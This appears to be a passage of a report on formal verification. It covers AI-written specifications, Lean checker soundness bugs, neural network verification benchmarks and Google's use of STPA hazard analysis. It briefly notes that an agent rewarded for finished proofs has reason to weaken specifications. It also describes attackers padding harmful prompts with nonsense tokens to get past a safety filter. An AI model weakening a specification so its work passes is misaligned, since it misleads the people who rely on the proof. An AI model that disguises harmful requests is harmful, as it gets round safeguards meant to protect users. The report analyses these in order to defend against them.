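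Similarly, in software, if a description of a processor accidentally rules out every possible run, any program counts as "safe". A specification can also be too weak. For example, a kernel that runs only the idle thread would satisfy the specification for seL4's scheduler. An agent that is rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to favour such statements, since weakening a specification is often easier than fixing a bug.

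Tolmach and Klaus collect measurements of how often AI gets specifications wrong. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models wrote program specifications that sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the faults.

Other errors occur when a formal model doesn't match the real program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original paper on the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. An AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, kept old votes. If a server votes for B and then switches to C, the real code replaces the first vote but the model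 keeps both, so a proof about the model's elections might not apply to the real ones. Formal models written by the leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

The library project avoided much of this risk by taking its specifications from existing fuzz tests. Those tests had already caught real bugs, so they were capable of failing. The same form of statement applies to all 239 entry points, so checking that form once helps with all of them. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier use of this idea. A tool takes code written in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. People then review the tool instead of a new specification for each translation.

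This works when a property has the same form for many programs, such as "does not crash" or "behaves like the original". The rules of a payroll system can't be generated that way, so someone has to find out what they are, as Amazon's engineers had to do for their authorization engine.

### Bugs in the proof checker

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from the rules of its logic. A soundness bug can let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Researchers had usually treated this as a remote risk, because checkers are small and experts have examined them for years.

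In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in its checker, which they call the kernel. Lean's chief architect, De Moura (2026), says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean. The company used it to make Lean 4.33.1 display a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem with the marks that normally mean a proof has passed. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the same theorem is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

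Kleppmann had thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, partly because the checker would itself be verified. Lean had no verified checker when he wrote that, but it got one, con-leche, in October 2026. Con-leche is written in Lean and comes with a proof that, if standard set theory is consistent, it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

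This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official checker checked con-leche's proof. A soundness bug in that checker could in theory have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof triggered the bug. A more ordinary worry is that Lean's compiler might have introduced a mistake when it compiled con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's, so running both checkers gives good protection against compiler bugs. Both checkers could still share an error in the theory behind con-leche's proof.

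Lean now includes four additional checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them. This is a much stronger defence than a single program, but de Moura warns that the current method of rechecking doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, some of which have tens of millions of lines. Even an ordinary check can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

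Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries use Rocq, so Lean's bugs do not affect them, though a similar bug in Rocq could. But each compiled program has its own proof, usually much shorter than Mathlib, and a sceptic should be able to recheck one library without rechecking the other 122.

### Whether compilers and Linux come next

If proofs now take little effort to produce, the obvious next step is to verify larger and more important programs. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification, so that security may no longer depend on fixing each flaw before someone exploits it. A presentation by Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, of Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptography project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

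Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports an attempt to translate all of the Linux kernel's Rust code, about 92,000 lines, into a form that people or AI can reason about in Lean. No feature of the language caused a failure, and 27 of the 28 larger units that failed did so because descriptions of shared kernel code were missing. The company concludes that covering the rest is a single mechanical job instead of a new research problem for each driver. This early evidence is encouraging, but translation only prepares code for a proof, and most of the kernel consists of tens of millions of lines of C.

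Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the same company, think that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, for example, they say someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt. Their company sells this kind of expertise and Anthropic sells Claude, so each has an interest in its own side of the argument. But the error rates for AI-written specifications, which support Tolmach and Klaus's view, come from other researchers.

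The proofs can also be hard. When Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains, Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases in a development of 39,000 lines, but people still had to find the new proof strategies. He used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the library project suggests that later ones need less help, at least for properties as uniform as not crashing.

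Compilers are probably a better prospect than Linux. Their central requirement, that the compiled program behave as the source code says, is easy to state, and CompCert's developers proved it for a C compiler without AI. For Linux, the difficulty depends heavily on the property being proved. A proof that one driver never writes outside its own memory seems feasible. A proof that the entire kernel does what it should would need a specification that nobody has written, and it would have to account for many processors running kernel code at once. seL4's designers avoided that problem by using one processor, and Claude's library proofs avoid it by assuming one thread.

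Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends a more cautious plan. It rates widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for verification, provided that someone has concrete plans to get the verified version adopted, and suggests other security measures for larger programs. The 123 libraries fit the size and usage criteria well. Adoption is less certain, because their maintainers will keep changing the code and each new version will need a new proof. Claude may be able to supply these proofs cheaply, but a few weeks' work on fixed versions doesn't test that.

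Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". When verification took years, he argues, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others examined the results and built on them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine in the same way. He wants every announcement to name the property proved and list the proof's assumptions. For the libraries, the claim would be "does not crash when called through these entry points, with inputs under 64 MB, on one thread of a simulated RISC-V computer".

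## Verifying neural networks, from aircraft collision avoidance to large models

A proof like Claude's could show that the program running a neural network never crashes, but this would do little to reassure a pilot, because the program mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets automatically. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them when the network will warn of a collision.

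Researchers therefore treat the network as a mathematical function *f* and try to prove that its output stays safe for a whole set of inputs. If *X* is the set of inputs and *S* the set of safe outputs, the statement to prove is:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *S*

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *S*. Showing that none exists proves the statement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property. For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and *S* the outputs that give the photograph's correct label.

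### Why each unit can double the work

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A ReLU is active when its input sum is positive, and it passes that sum on unchanged. When the sum is negative, the ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. If we knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to a linear function, which standard software could verify quickly. But each unit has two possible states, so *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

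This is another case of state explosion. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of a notoriously hard logic problem into a question about a ReLU network. No known method is fast on every network, so a practical verifier has to avoid examining most of the combinations.

Suppose a toy network receives *x*, a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, between −1 (left) and 1 (right). It outputs *y*, the strength of the steering correction:

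`a = ReLU(x)`
`b = ReLU(−x)`
`y = a + b`

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. It holds because, for any input, one of the two units outputs 0 and the other outputs the car's distance from the centre, which is at most 1.

The way to check this with the least computation is to calculate an interval for each unit and pass it on to the next layer. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation allows *a* and *b* to both be 1, which would require the car to be at both edges of the lane at once.

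The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the first unit into its two cases:

| Case | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit active (*x* ≥ 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| First unit inactive (*x* ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the requirement. The split also fixed the state of the second unit, so the verifier needed two cases instead of four.

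Intervals become less precise with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for part of a more precise calculation, the final bounds changed by less than 6 in networks with four layers, but by almost 800 in one with six.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The first well-known networks to be checked this way belonged to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 networks that could replace the table and together took up less than 3 megabytes.

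Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out bad advice in an encounter that wasn't simulated.

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Reluplex starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems about these networks within 93 seconds, while the general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and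 CVC4 solved none of them within four hours each.

The researchers then checked ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Time for the networks settled |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
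| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | None settled |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

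The 35 failures of the second property occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was later judged acceptable, which may well be right, but it means that experts had written a requirement that didn't match what they wanted, even for a system with only five inputs. The failure of the last property was a real fault, in which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

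Proof time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. In a robustness test around one point, the proof took six seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were fully sound. The proofs also covered only the advice and did not show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing work on the safety of the lookup table.

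### Straight lines and branch and bound

Verifiers have improved enormously since then. The leading one, alpha-beta-CROWN, replaces intervals with straight lines. If a unit's sum *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

In the toy network, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1 for both units, so *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, *x* cancels out and leaves *y* ≤ 1. This proves the requirement without any split, because both lines are functions of the same input.

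The lines are still approximations. At *z* = 0, a ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows anything up to 0.5. In a deep network these gaps accumulate. Alpha-beta-CROWN reduces them by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines, the "alpha" in its name, to make the overall bound as tight as it can. If the bound still doesn't prove the requirement, it uses branch and bound, which splits a unit into its active and inactive cases and calculates new bounds for each. It drops any case in which the bounds prove the requirement and keeps splitting the others. The "beta" part builds the conditions of each split into the bound calculation, so that a GPU can process thousands of cases at once.

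The best evidence of what these tools can do comes from an annual competition, whose organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that alpha-beta-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Time limits ranged from about 20 seconds per question to an average of 20 minutes. Some of the results were:

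| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all by counterexample |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu question within the limit of 116 seconds, although some had originally taken days.

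The overall figure of 94% somewhat overstates performance, because almost a third of the questions concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels, but failed on many questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters.

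Neural networks can be hard to verify even when they are trained to make verification easier. One such classifier of small photographs labels 85% of test images correctly, but the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the images that the label is correct and stays the same under small changes to every pixel. Another 14% remained undecided after 1,000 seconds per image.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from alpha-beta-CROWN, 94 from another tool, NeuralSAT, and 955 from a new tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Rocq checked Claude's library proofs, but accepting a network verifier's "proved" usually means trusting a large program and its floating-point arithmetic. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful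 for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions with no penalties.

### How far this is from a language model

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The second comparison is more relevant because language models are also transformers.

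Transformers are hard to verify because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others. A layer of ReLUs multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then puts the results through a curved function called softmax. Straight lines fit both steps poorly. To make the competition's transformers manageable, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about these transformers, but the designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to reveal incorrect proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

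Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers keep the weights and the coefficients of the lines on a single GPU. They divided the weights of wide networks between two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights solves only part of the problem.

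Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe end-to-end checks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They believe these are the first such checks on a model this size. For results that span several layers, they estimated the approximation error from samples and doubled it for safety, so these results are weaker than a full proof. On the next larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples suggested that the claims being checked might be true in up to 91% of cases.

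Each of these checks also covers only one sentence that a user could type. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers allowed those numbers to change by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so all the other inputs in the set correspond to no text.

A useful property would have to cover many different texts, far too many to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification is practical only when the inputs follow a pattern that a verifier can use, such as a grammar.

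In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build such a set from synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable versions, there are nearly 10 million possible sentences. They draw a region around the five versions of each word and combine the regions, which covers every sentence without listing any. They use this method to check the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models, but only one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

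They also found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. For those sentences, a perfect verifier with unlimited memory would report that the model isn't robust. Sometimes the new prediction may be as good as the old one, so it isn't clear that the model should have to pass this robustness check.

Other projects prove narrower results. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one small mechanism in GPT-2 with a simple program and proved several properties of it over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

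*BlockCert* (2025) approximates TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, block by block and includes a theorem, proved in Lean, about how the errors add up. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that no block amplifies differences in its input. If each of 20 later blocks could double a difference, an error in the first block could grow about a millionfold. The researchers could not prove the assumption for every block of a real model, and they do not claim a guarantee for all possible inputs.

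### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

Even with more computing power, someone would still have to specify what to prove. Katz and colleagues could write down requirements for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The inputs to a network that processes camera images are pixels. To require that such a network detect every pedestrian, someone would have to write a formula that uses only pixel values to pick out every image that shows one, so that *X* contains all of them. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why developers train networks for this task.

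*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives, in words, the sample requirement that the controller "always predicts a *RIGHT* turn if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn". The hard part is defining "indicates" in terms a verifier can use.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that realistic inputs usually have no precise definition, so researchers use small regions around the training examples instead. This is why local robustness is so common. If a network detects a woman in a photograph of a street, a robustness proof can show that it still detects her when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The proof does not cover her turning round, opening an umbrella or stepping out from behind a van. Even this narrow property can fail. For the competition's traffic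 sign classifiers, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

Verification can cover more realistic changes if another network draws the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a vehicle at that distance from the camera. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Because the combined network has only five inputs, a verifier can check whether the estimate is right for whole ranges of them. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never draws a vehicle in fog.

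Text raises the same problem. The competition's text classifiers detect medical questions to a chatbot, or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no sentence anyone could write.

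For a chatbot's answers, the safe set *S* is just as hard to define. A list of forbidden words would block a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia but allow instructions for mixing them that used only brand names. Some wrong answers also matter much more than others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) argues that a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" treats a marginal violation like a severe one.

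Good specifications are possible where the network controls something that physics describes well. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives one from a mathematical model of two cars on a highway. If the network met it, the cars would never crash, however long the trip. Within its model of the cars, this specification is much closer to what passengers care about than robustness to slightly altered pixels. The network failed to meet it, and the verifier found whole regions of counterexamples. This was partly because the simulator used for training had always allowed full braking power and very rarely made the car in front brake, so the network had learned to rely on better brakes than the specification guaranteed.

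### Proving the software around the network

The same physics can protect a car with an unverified network. A short program, called a runtime shield, could calculate the smallest safe gap from the speeds and the weakest braking allowed, and override the network whenever its output would make the gap too small. If engineers prove the shield correct, the guarantee applies to any network, even one with a trillion parameters that developers retrain every week. seL4 and Amazon's authorization engine help protect much larger systems in a similar way.

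*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that shields disrupt what the network was doing and add computation at every step. It also describes a way to combine shields with verification, in which a verifier first identifies the inputs for which the network is safe by itself, and the shield then runs only for the rest. This looks like the most practical use of network verification for small controllers, because the verifier doesn't have to prove the network safe for every input.

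Nearly all the available guarantees for language models concern something other than the model's own computation. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists several kinds, including statistical guarantees for a given range of prompts and monitors that enforce rules about an AI agent's actions. One example comes from Erase-and-Check, a program that looks for harmful requests hidden by extra text. It removes tokens from a prompt and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of nonsense to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the original request. Erase-and-Check will therefore catch the disguised version if the filter recognises the original, but there is no proof that the filter will recognise it.

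Critics can fairly say that this approach leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the model's output is correct and safe. *Vertex-Softmax* acknowledges that these methods matter in practice but notes that they do not certify what the transformer itself computes in the worst case. A program can stop an AI agent from deleting files outside one folder because the command names the file, but it generally cannot determine whether code the agent writes inside the folder contains a hidden security hole, or whether the agent's medical advice is right. Even if Donaldson's Keystone project shows that the infrastructure runs a language model exactly as its developers intended, the model could still give dangerous answers.

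A shield also needs reliable information. Radar can measure the gap to the car in front without a neural network. But if a car can detect pedestrians only with a camera and a neural network, even a braking program that has been proved correct will not brake for a pedestrian the network misses.

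## Hazard analysis of Google's software systems

In 2021, a Google program that adjusts how much computing capacity each of the company's services may use received wrong information about a critical service. The program worked as designed, and caused a major outage several weeks later. A proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the outage unless someone had first asked what would happen if its information was wrong.

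Google now looks for such problems with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that models a system as controllers, commands and feedback. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it in the early 2000s, and others have since applied it to subjects including spacecraft and AI developers. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by USENIX, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain why the company adopted it. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, had long given each service a small budget of acceptable errors and studied outages after they happened. This works for brief interruptions, but not for privacy breaches or lost data, where even one case is unacceptable.

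### Starting from failures or from control

Most safety engineers use older methods that start from failures. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes the two most common.

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with a known accident and work down to its causes, joining the causes with "and" or "or". For example, a train hits a car at a level crossing if the car is on the track and the barrier is up. The barrier is up if its motor has jammed, the sensor missed the train, or the controller sent no command. The analysts then list the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident.

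Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Analysts fill in a table with every component, each way it can fail and what would follow. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first.

Both methods can cover software, but they lead analysts to focus on things that break. An analyst who starts from a list of components may never consider a queue of traffic on the rails.

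In STPA, accidents result from inadequate control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls, and feedback to keep that model accurate. A thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a stored value for the room's temperature and a thermometer. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the room will get cold even though every part works.

### The quota program, step by step

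Each service at Google has a quota, which limits the resources it can use. A program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its limit, so that the spare capacity can be used elsewhere.

An analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved will accept. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) lists the losses for an online service as lost revenue, lost trust, breaches of the law, and injury or death. A quota that is too low most obviously threatens revenue and trust.

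Analysts next identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the rightsizer, one hazard might be that a critical service has, or is about to have, a smaller quota than it needs. Including "or is about to have" means that the system counts as hazardous as soon as someone schedules a bad reduction, while there is still time to cancel it. Analysts then turn each hazard into constraints. Here, quotas must stay above what services need, and someone must find out if a quota is about to fall too low.

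The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. A simple version for the rightsizer would be:

`commands: engineers → rightsizer → quota system → service`
`feedback: engineers ← rightsizer ← quota system ← service`

For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe. There are only four types of unsafe control action. In this table, the second example is Google's and the others are invented:

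| Type | Example for the command "reduce the quota" |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | An idle service keeps a huge quota while a busy one runs out of capacity |
| Given when it is unsafe | The rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service needs |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rightsizer reduces a quota just before a predictable rush of users |
| Stopped too soon or applied for too long | The rightsizer keeps lowering a quota in steps after use has begun to rise |

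Google's example gives a safety requirement: the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. Engineers can use this in designs and tests, but it doesn't explain how the rightsizer might come to break the rule. For that, analysts write causal scenarios, which also fall into four groups:

| Where the problem lies | How the service could end up with too little |
|---|---|
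| The controller | The rightsizer has the right figures but calculates the wrong quota |
| The feedback | The figure for current use is too low |
| The path of the command | The rightsizer orders a small cut, but the quota system carries out an older, larger one |
| The controlled process | The quota system receives the right order and applies it to the wrong service |

Google's analysts soon focused on the feedback the rightsizer received. Several data collectors supplied the figure for current use, and complicated logic combined their results. Engineers had given much more attention to how the rightsizer calculated quotas than to the figures it received.

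Suppose the rightsizer sets each quota 25% above current use. A service that uses 800 processors gets a quota of 1,000. If half the collectors stop reporting, the rightsizer receives a figure of 400 and sets the quota at 500, so the service loses 300 of the processors it is using.

In 2021, the rightsizer received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Its designers had built in a delay of several weeks before such a cut took effect so that someone could step in, but nobody received a message about the pending cut. The system stayed in a hazardous state for weeks, until the cut took effect and an outage began.

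Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. In this account, indicators showed the coming cut, but no engineer was monitoring them. In both accounts, the precaution was useless because no feedback reached a person who could act on it.

The older methods could have found part of this problem, since "Collector reports a figure that is too low" is an ordinary entry in an FMEA table. The missing message is harder to find by listing failures, because no component was supposed to send one. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that the scenario with the wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" during the analysis, but they don't say whether the analysts already knew about the outage. If they did, the example is weak evidence that STPA predicts outages, though it still explains the method well.

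Controllers can also be people. Thomas and colleagues analyse an engineer who can roll a faulty service back to its previous version. It would be unsafe not to roll back while the new version is harming customers, or to roll back to a version that has a security hole or no longer matches the database. In one of their scenarios, the engineer has already made an emergency repair by hand. When the engineer later orders a rollback, the deployment software detects that the running system differs from its records and blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the repair. The outage continues, although the order and the block were both reasonable.

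### Why the diagrams have to be small

Software engineers at Google usually draw data-flow diagrams, which show how information and requests move between components. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call a diagram with more than 100 nodes overwhelming and say such diagrams are almost always incomplete or out of date. Holthaus shows a diagram with 33 boxes and calls it simple by Google's standards.

A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. One from a real analysis had only four, and the analysts noticed almost immediately that one controller lacked information it needed for its decisions because it received no feedback from another. The diagrams can be this small because analysts group components by what they control and examine the inside of a box only when a scenario involves its internal workings.

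The amount of work depends largely on the size of the diagram. Suppose a system has 12 controllers and each can give five commands. That makes 60 commands and, with four types of unsafe action, 240 combinations to consider. At ten minutes each, this takes 40 hours. Whether a command is safe depends on the context, so the analysts might consider every combination in three contexts, such as normal traffic, peak traffic and a failed data centre, which would take 120 hours. With 100 controllers, the same procedure would take 1,000 hours, not including the time needed to write causal scenarios.

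The work grows in proportion to the number of commands, much more slowly than the exponential growth that model checkers face, but only because the analysts consider one command at a time. The count of 240 excludes the 1,770 possible pairs of the 60 commands in the example.

Simplifying the diagram can also hide problems. In the rightsizer's control structure, one arrow for current use stands for all the collectors and the logic that combines them. Google's analysts found the weakness by examining what that arrow represented, and would have missed it if they had treated the arrow as a plain measurement. A control structure can also leave out dependencies that involve no control. Two services may appear as unconnected boxes even though the failure of one network would stop both.

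Holthaus says that STPA narrows a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. This saves a lot of work if those lines include the relevant code, which depends on how well the analysts diagrammed the system's control structure.

### Seven flaws in 27 hours

The most detailed result comes from Google Maps. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a design for a program to keep road closures up to date. The program would receive a file of all current closures, compare it with the previous file and add any new closures to the map's database. Everyone who looked at the design thought it was ready.

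Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA. One loss they considered was Google Maps sending drivers into a parade. They asked how a closure could be missing from the map, and found this sequence:

| File received | Is the parade in the file? | What the program does | Is the closure on the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | No | Nothing | No |
| Version 2 | Yes | Finds the new closure and tries to add it, but the request fails | No |
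| Version 3 | Yes | Finds no difference from version 2 and does nothing | No |

The closure would never appear, because the design assumed that the map always matched the previous file. Retrying the request would help only if one of the retries worked. A safer design would compare each new file with the map instead of the previous file.

The first session exposed three flaws, and the developers asked for more sessions. In total, five engineers found and fixed seven flaws in about 27 hours of combined work. The fixes only required rewriting the design document because nobody had built the program yet.

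This is good evidence that the analysis added something, because an ordinary review had already approved the design. It is less clear how much STPA itself contributed, since the extra hours alone would probably have exposed some of the seven flaws. Thomas and colleagues say the work took 26 hours and prevented a major outage for all users in a region. They also say the flaws would have taken up weeks or months "in testing or post-launch" without STPA, so testing might have caught some of them before they did harm.

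Falzone and Treynor Sloss report more broadly that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems, that each analysis took engineer-weeks, and that the work revealed hundreds of scenarios "with a wide range of impacts". Engineers addressed these with both quick fixes and planned redesigns. According to his speaker biography in *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), Ruben Barroso has used STPA and a related method for investigating accidents on dozens of critical internal systems over five years.

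Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google who also appears on the podcast, says the most common problem was broken feedback, followed by nobody being able to state what the system was for. The second finding is plausible, and it is valuable even without a count of prevented outages, because a team that can't state a system's goal will have trouble deciding whether any of its behaviour is safe.

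These accounts lack important data on what similar teams found in the same time without STPA, how many of the hundreds of scenarios turned out to be impossible or harmless, and whether the systems Google analysed went on to have fewer outages. If 270 out of 300 scenarios were false leads, engineers would have spent much of their time ruling them out. As with other experience reports, the people describing the results also promote the method.

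Google could test hazard analysis better than most organisations by choosing half of a group of similar services at random, analysing those first, and comparing outages in the two halves over the next two years. Serious outages are rare, so the test would need to include many services or count near misses as well.

Thomas and colleagues say that STPA has several times identified a critical flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. Such predictions could be more convincing than claims about outages that never happened, because they are easier to check. But Thomas and colleagues do not identify the cases in their slides or report how many other predicted outages failed to occur. The cases they describe also show that finding a flaw doesn't help if engineers don't fix it in time.

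### Teaching engineers to use it

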